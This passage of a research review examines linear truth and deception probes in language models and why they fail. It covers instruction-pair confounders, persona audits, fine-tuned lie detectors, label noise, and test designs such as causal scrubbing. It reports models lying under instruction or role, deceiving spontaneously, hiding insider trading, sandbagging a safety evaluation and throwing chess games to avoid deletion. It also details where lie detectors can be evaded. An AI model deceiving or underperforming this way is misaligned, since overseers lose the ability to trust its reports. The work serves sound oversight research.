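That is also the best evidence in these studies for a general truth signal, since sums and cities have little else in common. The signal doesn't extend to harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities had 0.57, although those lists used the same facts and almost the same wording. Performance had already dropped at lists of three, where the model can no longer just check that both cities fit.

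Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones. The question alone barely changed them. At "Answer:" the model is about to output yes or no, so a probe there may be detecting that answer. This could also explain why probes trained on sums transferred to cities even better with such prompts. The result without a prompt is more convincing because it avoids this confounder.

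*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that models have truth directions of varying generality. This is a compromise between one universal direction and a separate one for every task, neither of which fits these findings. For simple facts in the middle layers of recent models, a fairly general direction seems the best explanation. For counting, longer calculations and the correctness of a model's own answers, the evidence favours narrower signals, or none that a linear probe can find. Poulis and colleagues can't say why, because their harder statements are also longer and they didn't check whether the model could judge them.

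A direction could also represent what a typical text would assert. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how training could produce this. In their simplified data, true statements tend to occur with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so a model can predict the next statement better if it tracks whether the previous one was true. Their one-layer model first memorised facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly, and they found signs of the same pattern in ordinary pretrained models. A direction learned this way would help the model predict what kind of text it is reading, and would match truth to the extent that reliable texts are accurate.

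A result from Farquhar and colleagues fits this reading. They applied unsupervised methods to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With a plain prompt, accuracy on Chinchilla was poor, but it improved when the prompt included an instruction to take questions literally and avoid myths. That instruction changes what the rest of the text is likely to assert without changing the facts. The methods may also have found a different direction for each prompt, and other models showed less systematic differences. The choice of speaker can matter in the same way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports that many lie-detection probes fail when a model plays someone with false beliefs.

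Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed", because people generally believe facts such as Paris being in France. A better test would include misconceptions that most texts repeat and true statements that few texts contain. Well-known myths are a poor choice, because a model's training data will also include many texts that correct them. Long calculations are better, since almost nobody has written down the answer to a random one. Poulis and colleagues' probes did worst on sums with two or three operations, which could mean that the direction tracked what texts usually assert or that the model couldn't do the sums. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need calculations that the model demonstrably gets right.

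## Deception and lie probes and what they turned out to track

Most of the truth probes above classified statements that researchers had written. A deception probe classifies what a model says in a conversation, to alert users when the model misleads someone. This introduces new confounders, because a model often lies in response to an instruction, a role or an incentive in its prompt. A probe that detects one of these causes will look like a lie detector as long as the cause occurs together with the lie.

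### One statement under two instructions

Several later papers start from a strong result in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training pairs behind it. Both examples in a pair contain the same factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, which the researchers insert as the model's response. Before the statement, one example instructs the model to "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other instructs it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to predict which instruction the model received. It skips the last five tokens of the statement, which usually settle whether the statement is true.

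Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on very different material, including a model that conceals insider trading and a model that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROC on such datasets is above 0.96, and Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, cites 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B. This is better evidence than a high score on new sentences of the same kind, because the training data contains nothing like the trading scenario.

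Natarajan and colleagues also report that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that follow-up work found it often flagged fiction and role-play. When they used the same pair of instructions with Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe had an AUROC of only 0.374 on one part of MASK, the honesty benchmark that Heidari and colleagues also used.

The training pairs can't establish that the probe detects deception, because each response is labeled by its instruction, honest or deceptive. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Zou and colleagues, who devised this kind of contrast, used only true statements. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copied that setup almost exactly. If they also used only true statements, their training data contain no lies. The label then also matches whether the response follows the instruction, because a true statement follows the honest instruction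 and violates the deceptive one. Skipping the last five tokens hides from the probe whether the response follows the instruction only when the earlier tokens don't settle whether the statement is true.

### An audit with role-playing models

Max von Klinski and colleagues audited this probe and several others in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026). They wrote prompts for 15 personas who reject established facts, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B 1,486 questions, once with a persona and once with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and collected 8,916 responses. For example, the model answered that the 1969 Moon landing was real when prompted as an assistant, and that the government had faked it when prompted as a conspiracy theorist.

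The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as assistants and clearly contradicted the facts when playing their personas. They call the persona's answer a lie because it contradicts what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

In these data, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) predicts the label perfectly, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version, shared-persona prefill. They inserted both answers after the same persona prompt, so a probe can no longer do well by recognising the prompt. For instance, the conspiracy theorist says in one example that the landing was real and in the other that the government faked it.

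The table gives the AUROCs of seven earlier probes and the researchers' own on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC above 0.5 means a probe tends to rank true answers as more honest than false ones. The last three columns show separate tests in which the false answer is more likely, agrees with a persona's belief, or complies with an instruction.

| Training contrast | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
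|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
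| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first row shows the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which seemed to detect the personas' lies. Its AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 once both answers shared a persona prompt, so most of its apparent success came from the prompts. Researchers train the "Did you lie?" probe by asking the model whether its last answer was a lie and reading the activations at its yes or no. Its AUROC fell even further.

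Alternatively, the probes may have failed because a true answer is unnatural for a conspiracy theorist. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues also inserted both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one. The instruction-pair probe then scored 0.819 and the "Did you lie?" probe 0.991. Inserting text is evidently not enough to make these probes fail, and their scores depend on which answer fits the prompt.

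### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Under a persona prompt, a true answer differs from a false one in several ways besides being true. The model is less likely to produce it, it contradicts the persona's beliefs, and it departs from the assigned role. Von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset for each of these properties, in which truth is always opposed to that property.

The likelihood test is a quiz that awards a point for every wrong answer. After 16 rounds, most of them answered wrongly, the model gives the next wrong answer a probability of almost 1. A probe that treats likely text as honest will therefore score below 0.5. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the probe detects truth, because each question comes with the correct answer, labelled as a "factual assessment", and a probe could do well by checking whether the reply matches it.

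The persona-belief test describes a character called Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13. In the prompt, the model is playing Nora, but its reply may agree or disagree with her, which separates her belief from any instruction to express it. The true reply is 42 and the false one is 13.

In one example from the compliance test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true reply is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false reply is "[11]", which follows it. Other examples require parentheses, so the kind of bracket doesn't reveal which reply is true. Truth and compliance are exact opposites in this dataset, so a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1, as on Jayabahu's rival trials.

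The DolusChat probe's score of 0.032 for truth is therefore 0.968 for compliance. Of the nine earlier probes, including the two not in the table, eight scored below 0.5 on Llama. The exception, which contrasts "yes" and "no" after "Are you being deceptive?", ranked answers backwards in the persona-belief test and with separate prompts. Reversing its sign would correct those results but lower its compliance score to 0.044.

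Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that truth and compliance are strongly but spuriously correlated in the earlier training data. This is plausible for the instruction-pair probe, whose training label agrees with compliance if all the statements are true. But a single concept of compliance doesn't explain the whole table. The DolusChat probe follows compliance almost completely in the bracket test, yet scores 0.901 for truth with shared persona prompts, where telling the truth means departing from the role. The probe trained on true and false statements shows the same pattern. Breaking a formatting rule and stepping out of character may produce quite different activations, or these two probes may respond to something narrower than compliance, such as an unexpected symbol.

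The compliance result also varies between models. Seven of the nine earlier probes fell below 0.5 on Gemma 3, but only four did on Gemma 4. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4, even though the training data and kind of classifier were the same. A researcher who tested it only on Gemma 3 would have concluded that it didn't have this confounder.

### Training against the confounders

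The new probe's data starts with simple statements of the kind Marks and Tegmark used, in affirmative and negated versions. Lennart Bürger, who co-wrote the audit, had trained probes on such statements in his earlier work on two truth directions. The new part of the data is questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the model gets a system prompt to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both possible answers and label "Yes" as honest. They confirmed that the models gave more than 99% of the probability to the false answer they were instructed to give.

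These questions make up a third of the training data. In the rest, the user asks for a fact, so a true statement is also the compliant one. A probe that detected only compliance would therefore classify about two thirds of the examples correctly, while one that detected truth could classify them all correctly. This difference is enough for the fitting procedure to favor a probe that detects truth.

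The new probe's perfect compliance score on Llama was to be expected, because the researchers had trained it on false answers that obeyed an instruction and true answers that broke one. Its likelihood score was also to be expected, because the obedient answers were far more likely. Von Klinski and colleagues say that these results should not be a big surprise. Nothing in the training data resembled Nora, but several earlier probes also scored 1.000 on that test, so it was evidently easy on Llama.

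The persona results are better evidence because the probe wasn't trained on any personas. When the researchers kept the older probe's two topics and added only the questions with forced wrong answers, its AUROC with shared persona prompts rose from 0.885 to 0.975, which suggests that these questions made the difference. But the improvement doesn't show that the new probe represents truth in general. On Gemma 3, its score for a wizard from the Harry Potter books was only 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about such fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one.

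On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of 1.000 with separate prompts, and 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three confounder tests. With shared persona prompts, its AUROC was 0.171. A researcher who checked only the three listed confounders would have missed this one and approved a probe that mostly gives reversed answers when the model plays a role.

The researchers don't identify the missing confounder. The model may be answering "Did you lie?" in character. A conspiracy theorist who has just said the Moon landing was real has, from his own point of view, lied. The test with Nora may not detect this because its prompt states only what she privately thinks about one sum, and leaves the model free to disagree with her.

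### Deceptive intent or the wording of the prompt

Natarajan and colleagues have a more favourable view of instruction pairs. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, layer and token selection. They used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from each choice. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the statements for 2.5% and the token selection for 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

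They infer that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of particular statements. On this view, changing the topic of the statements from whales to history makes little difference because the intent stays the same, while changing "overt lie" to "concealment" changes the intent.

The 70.6% figure doesn't establish this, because the share that a choice explains depends on how widely the researchers varied it. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 instruction pairs, including control pairs about jokes, ignorance and other non-deceptive behaviour, but on Gemma they compared only three middle and later layers. The statements varied in topic and structure, but all made factual claims. If the researchers had included the first few layers, or other kinds of text such as business emails, the choices of layer and text might have explained much more.

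A probe that detected the wording of an instruction would also respond to a change of wording. Since the instruction is the training label, a researcher can't use the pairs alone to distinguish an intention to deceive from a prompt about deception. That would require cases in which a model is told to deceive but doesn't intend to, or intends to deceive without being told to.

One of Natarajan and colleagues' examples fits the compliance explanation better than the intent explanation. They had the model play a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting or playing down information. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model told the truth, and the probe with the standard instruction pair flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that this probe may flag the truth as deceptive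 when the role calls for a lie. If so, it detects a departure from the role, as it seems to in the persona audit.

They propose matching probes to types of deception. They trained a probe for each of 16 types from a published taxonomy, such as evasion, forgery and lying under pressure. The standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, averaged 0.721, and choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset gave an average of 0.797.

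Some of that last gain must come from choosing the best probe after seeing the scores, as in a search over layers. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing the best probe on half of a dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences between the probes are partly real. In another test, on invented scenarios of a known type, the matching probe was among the best three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 by chance. Knowing the type of deception helps, but a company worried about lies it hasn't yet seen may not know the type.

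### Pirates, poets and the choice of layer

Kumar argues that probes are fragile because researchers train them on data that is too uniform. He trained probes on four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions that he instructed the models to answer honestly or falsely. On new questions of the same kind, every AUROC was at least 0.998. He then told the models to write in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a poet's or a robot's. The average AUROC fell to between 0.609 and 0.759 in the three smaller models and to 0.485 in the largest.

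Kumar suggests that the larger model follows the style instruction more faithfully and so overwrites the cues the probe had learned. To fix this, he added training examples in four of the styles and tested the probe on the other four. The probe's average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.983 for the largest model. He concludes that the poor result for that model was entirely an artefact of the training data.

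The two figures come from different layers, however. The table compares them on the same four unseen styles.

| Layer of Gemma 3 27B | Training data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Neutral style only | 0.485 |
| 34 | Neutral style only | 0.921 |
| 34 | Neutral and four other styles | 0.983 |

The probe at layer 34 scored 0.921 with the original training data. Adding varied styles raised the score by 0.062, while moving from layer 27 to layer 34 had raised it by 0.436. Kumar says he reselected the layer during the experiment with varied styles, so those data may also have helped him find the better layer. But the collapse to chance was mostly a property of layer 27, which he had chosen as the best layer using only neutral data.

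Kumar also checked whether the models had lied when he told them to. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway. If the probe detected lies, it should have scored these like honest answers. Instead, the probe's AUROC on the largest model was 1.000 for the successful lies and 0.998 for the failed ones. Kumar accepts that this favours the explanation that the probe detects the prompt's instruction to deceive, although he does not rule out that it detects an intention the model failed to carry out. If it does detect the instruction, training on several styles would produce a probe that detects deceptive instructions across styles, including pirate speech.

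He did rule out the rival explanation that the probe was detecting the model's uncertainty about the next token, which may be higher when it lies. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, removing the part of the probe's signal that uncertainty could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

A larger problem is that a probe trained on one kind of deception can fail on another. Kumar trained probes on three kinds and tested each one on the other two. In the largest model, the probe trained on instructed false answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, where the model contradicts its own stated belief. He tried the varied styles only on the instructed answers, so he hasn't shown that they help a probe recognise a new kind of lie.

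### Lies that nobody asked for

The most worrying lies in deployment are those that no prompt asks for. Luikham's steering experiments compared instructed deception with spontaneous deception, which the prompt only makes tempting. Luikham also trained probes on both kinds. On responses in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

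A confounder would produce this asymmetry. Every example of instructed deception contains an instruction to deceive, so a probe trained on those examples can rely on the instruction, which is missing from spontaneous deception. A probe trained on spontaneous deception never learns to rely on it. Luikham similarly suggests that the labels may have made the spontaneous-deception probe less dependent on its setting, because a judge model labelled the spontaneous responses by reading them, while the prompt alone determined the labels of the instructed ones.

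Instructed and spontaneous deception seem to have something in common. Luikham computed a direction for each from the response tokens, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, far above the level expected for random directions. But a probe trained on instructed deception to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty transferred badly, correctly labelling only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications.

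*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an overall AUROC of 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B with a detector trained on DolusChat. However, only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test responses were unprompted, and two versions of the detector scored 0.72 and 0.53 on those. Overall AUROC averages over all pairs of deceptive and honest responses, so a detector could score 0.53 on the 122 unprompted lies and still reach 0.98 by ranking every prompted lie above every honest response.

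Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found even worse transfer between kinds of lie. They tested probes for the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by models in different situations. At the deeper of two layers, a linear probe scored 0.84 when the model pretended to be something it wasn't, but 0.13 when it denied knowing how to carry out a dangerous task. These denials comply with the model's safety training, so a probe that classifies compliant answers as honest would produce this low score, but Moustafa and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

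A more complex probe, which could also use products of activation entries, did not solve the problem. It averaged 0.42 over the four datasets and both layers, compared with 0.47 for the linear probe. New probes trained and tested within a single dataset scored between 0.75 and 1.00. Those probes used the model's activations after a follow-up question and could rely on any confounder in their dataset, so their scores show only that lies and honest answers were distinguishable within each dataset.

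### Detectors made by fine-tuning

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) published a larger study of transfer, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August 2026. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie. Because this method changes the models' own weights instead of training a probe on their activations, the study doesn't directly test what a linear probe can find, but its training labels can go wrong in the same way.

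The dataset contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a model plays a company representative and contradicts a fact it states correctly elsewhere. In another, it chooses the wrong chess move after being warned that it will be deleted if its rating is too high. In a third, it picks a wrong answer marked with a star but never mentions the star when explaining its choice.

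The researchers trained the detectors on half the types of lie and tested them on the other half. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the original model without any fine-tuning. Mixing more types into the training data did not help.

When detectors did transfer, the settings tended to look alike. A detector trained on models that denied being able to produce ASCII pictures also worked on the chess examples, since both involve claiming to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface features of each setting during fine-tuning.

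They also consider whether any detector could have done better. A model that picks the starred answer may have no access to the reason for its choice when it later writes an explanation. It would then be making up a plausible reason without concealing anything, and training could not teach it to report a fact it can't access. In support of this, models judged transcripts more accurately when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" The difference could also come from role-play, because a model still in character might avoid admitting a lie.

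### Uncertain labels

These studies all assume that the researchers know which responses are lies. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled responses with simple rules, such as counting a changed answer as sycophancy if it moved towards the user's opinion. When they had GPT-5 check the labels with full information about each case, about 25% of them changed. Some of the answers had probably changed through random variation rather than sycophancy.

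A short calculation shows how much such errors matter. Suppose that a detector is perfect but a share *e* of the labels in each group is wrong, at random. A lie and an honest response are correctly labelled in (1 − *e*)² of all pairs, and the detector ranks these correctly. In 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the pairs, both responses are really lies or both are really honest, so it gets half of them right by luck. In the remaining *e*², the labels are reversed and it gets every pair wrong. Its AUROC is

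(1 − *e*)² + *e*(1 − *e*) = 1 − *e*.

If 25% of labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75. GPT-5 changed 25% of the labels in the study, so the share still wrong is probably smaller. Random errors in 25% of labels also couldn't explain why the detectors reached 0.95 on familiar types. But if the errors follow a pattern, such as agreement with the user, a detector can learn the pattern and score well on the wrong labels.

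In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something. Chughtai had also worked on the instruction-pair probe.

Much misleading behaviour doesn't meet this definition. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, while a bluffing poker player acts on a belief about how an opponent will react. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the insect. To tell the difference, a researcher has to vary what the other person knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly, as Shkolnikov tried to do with Amy. A detector trained on reflexive deception may not detect the planned kind.

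Sometimes an apparent lie is better explained as following an instruction. In an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset, a user asked a question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, apparently lying to prevent harm, but then explained that it had answered wrongly on purpose to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to mislead the user would be unlikely to reveal this, although Smith and colleagues allow that a more capable model might have kept quiet.

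### Whether a model in a role can lie

Researchers disagree most about role-play. Smith and colleagues compare it to acting, in which people say false things but expect the audience to know they are fiction. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the President. The model lied as the agent, but it also described snapping to attention and keeping its face calm, as if it were writing a story. When they asked the model who would probably send such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question may have introduced that possibility, so the guess doesn't prove that the model regarded the scene as fiction while answering the original prompt.

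A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. They found it very hard to get Gemini to give up this identity, whereas after the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They think Gemini may have come to believe it was Qwen, in which case saying so wasn't a lie.

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the question by measuring lies against the assistant's default belief. They do this for safety reasons, because a user who reads that the Moon landing was fake gets the same false information whatever the model "believes" in its role. Anyone can also check the default belief by asking the assistant the same question several times.

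The definition of lying can reverse the result of an audit. If lying means contradicting the persona's belief instead of the model's default belief, the conspiracy theorist lies when he says that the landing was real, and every label under the shared persona prompt flips. With no change to either probe, the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 would then score 0.829 instead of 0.171, and the researchers' own probe would score 0.012 instead of 0.988. A company that wants to protect users from false information needs the default-belief definition, but that definition may not measure whether a model is trying to mislead anyone.

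### Reasons for optimism

Researchers who remain hopeful often narrow the target from deception to statements that the model believes to be false. For many plain facts, they can check what the model believes by asking it in neutral conditions, rephrasing the question, and seeing whether its answers agree. Kretschmar and colleagues take this approach in Liars' Bench, which avoids the need to decide whether a model has a plan.

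Smith and colleagues call this narrower target promising, because falsehoods are much easier to elicit than strategic deception and a detector could also check a model's answers to follow-up questions. They still expect the same difficulties with reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs. The narrower target also leaves out some deception because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, a model can hide a great deal without stating anything false.

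Some results are more encouraging. Luikham found a direction partly shared by instructed and spontaneous deception, and a probe that worked for both, though only in one model. After a fairly small change to the training data, the audit's new probe stayed at or above 0.900 in all three models, with both separate and shared prompts. Hopkins and colleagues found that a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, could identify its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when asked. That makes fine-tuning look less necessary, but these were lies in the researchers' own settings, and a model with a reason to hide its lies might not admit to them.

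Reliable labels can also come from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the model writes that it plans to mislead the user, few people would dispute the label. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models, but it introduces a new confounder because every positive example contains a written plan to deceive. A probe could learn to detect the written plan and miss a model that deceives without writing one.

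## Designing a test that the expected concept can fail

Researchers found many of the confounders in truth and deception probes only when they tested other groups' published probes on new data. The researchers who train a probe can do much of this testing themselves before they name the probe's direction. Barez and colleagues report recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. For a claim about a concept, this means finding cases where the concept and its rivals would produce different results, and committing to those predictions before running the test.

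### The procedure

1. State the claim, with the model, layer, token position and kind of text it applies to.
2. List the rival hypotheses that would also explain the result so far.
3. Write down what each hypothesis predicts in each condition.
4. Fix the layer, the metric and the threshold for passing.
5. Run the conditions in which the predictions differ.
6. Report all the results, including failures, and reduce the claim to what they support.

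A researcher who has already seen the scores can go wrong at any of the first four steps, for example by deciding that an awkward condition was never part of the claim. Sending those steps to a colleague before running the test makes such changes visible.

### A sycophancy direction

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a researcher looks for a sycophancy direction by comparing two groups of answers. In the positive examples, the user states a wrong opinion and the model agrees. In the negative examples, the user gives no opinion and the model answers correctly. A linear probe separates new examples of the same kind almost perfectly.

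The claim must include a definition of sycophancy. An answer is sycophantic if the model replaces its usual answer with the user's. To find the usual answer, the researcher asks each question 20 times without including a user's opinion and takes the most common reply. The model counts as confident if it gives that reply at least 19 times, and as unsure if it gives it 10 to 14 times. The claim is that sycophantic answers score higher than all others along the direction at layer 20, measured at the last token of the answer.

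At least three other concepts also explain the result so far. The direction may represent agreement, which also occurs when the user is right, or the presence of a user's opinion in the prompt. It may also represent low confidence, because a model probably agrees with mistaken users more often when it is uncertain.

The table shows the percentage of answers the probe should flag under each hypothesis. The figures are illustrative, calculated by assuming that a probe flags 90% of answers with the property it detects and 10% of the rest.

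| Condition | User's opinion | Model's answer | Confidence | Sycophancy | Agreement | Opinion present | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | Usual | High | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neutral, unsure | None | Usual | Low | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Honest agreement | Same as the usual answer | Usual | High | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Disagreement | Against the usual answer | Usual | High | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
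| Giving in | Against the usual answer | User's | High | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Giving in, unsure | Against the usual answer | User's | Low | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The original data came mostly from the top and bottom rows, where all four hypotheses predict 10% and 90%. Examples of honest agreement separate sycophancy from agreement in general, examples of disagreement separate it from the presence of an opinion, and the two remaining rows separate it from low confidence.

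Next, the researcher settles the analysis without using the test examples. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this rule even for the averages used to rescale the activations. For the sycophancy probe, a reasonable pass criterion would be to test 100 answers in each condition and require the probe to flag at least 70% in both conditions where the model gives in and at most 30% in each of the other four. At the rates in the table, a sycophancy probe would almost certainly pass, and each rival would almost certainly fail.

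Real probes often mix several properties. Suppose the average scores, from top to bottom of the table, are 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. If the effects of the properties add up, subtracting one condition's score from another's gives the contribution of each property.

| Property | Comparison | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Neutral, unsure − neutral | 0.1 |
| Opinion present | Disagreement − neutral | 0.2 |
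| Agreement | Honest agreement − disagreement | 0.4 |
| Sycophancy | Giving in − honest agreement | 0.2 |

Together these effects account for the 0.9 gap in the original data, but sycophancy contributes only 0.2. Low confidence raises the score by 0.1 whether or not the model gives in, which is limited support for the assumption that the effects add up. The probe fails the test, and the researcher should report that it responds mainly to agreement.

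A pass would still leave some other explanations possible, because an answer that gives in to the user also departs from what the model usually says and is usually false. Researchers could add one condition in which the model is told to answer wrongly and the user has no opinion, and another in which the user presents good evidence, so that the model has a proper reason to change its answer. If the direction represents sycophancy, it should score low in both.

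Some conditions produce few examples. If the model gives in on 4% of the questions it is confident about, the researcher needs about 2,500 such questions to collect 100 examples, and the questions on which it gives in may be unusual in some other way. The researcher could instead insert the answers, as von Klinski and colleagues did in their audit of lie detectors. Matching questions across conditions is then easy, but the model has not itself given in. If natural and inserted answers produce different scores, the report should include both.

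The hypotheses also predict different effects of steering. If the direction represents sycophancy, subtracting it should make the model keep its usual answer when the user is wrong and still agree when the user is right. If it represents agreement in general, subtracting it might also make the model contradict users who are right.

### Causal scrubbing

The six conditions test a claim about one direction, while Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test a claim about how a whole network computes something. The researcher draws a graph of the network's components and another of the proposed algorithm, and states which component carries out each step. An automatic procedure then finds the activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true, swaps them, and measures how well the network still performs.

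In one of Redwood Research's examples, the network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D combines the two results, and C doesn't matter. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so A's activation on one should work equally well on the other. C's activation can come from any input. The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, making as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay about the same.

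Redwood Research replaces a component's activations with activations from other inputs, instead of setting them to zero or to their average, to test the claim that the component carries no relevant information about the particular input. Deleting the component would test whether the network can do without it, and could disrupt the network for unrelated reasons.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested causal scrubbing on small programs with known workings. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested all 24 hypotheses about that order. The more intermediate sums a hypothesis got wrong, the higher the error after swapping. But a false hypothesis can still pass if the swaps improve some answers and spoil others.

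In an example of this, a program adds several numbers, the last of which is always −1 or 1, and then mistakenly adds 2. Its error is therefore always 2. A false hypothesis states that the program ignores the last number, so the procedure replaces that number at random. In half of the cases the number stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter of cases, −1 replaces 1 and cancels the mistake, so the error is 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error is 4. The average is

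½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2.

The average error hasn't changed, so the false hypothesis passes perfectly. Looking at individual cases would expose it, because half the errors did change.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two algorithms that give the same results on the test inputs, even if they differ on other inputs. If the hypothesis is only that a component sorts a list, the test can't show which sorting method it uses.

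Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't eliminate every false hypothesis. It checks only whether inputs that the hypothesis puts in the same group are interchangeable for the component. In the original data for the sycophancy direction, all four hypotheses put the answers into the same two groups, so they would permit the same swaps and get the same result. Causal scrubbing therefore still needs a crossed design. With all six conditions, the agreement hypothesis permits swaps between honest agreement and giving in, and these swaps should change the output if the model uses the difference.

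### Statistical tests and known answers

A circuit rarely reproduces the model exactly, so researchers have to decide how much difference to tolerate. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on any example.
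- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should reveal nothing about the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into a model by hand and to four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The built-in circuits behaved as expected. Among the discovered circuits, the one for continuing repeated sequences passed two tests, and the one for completing the documentation of computer code passed the minimality test. In two of the discovered circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference.

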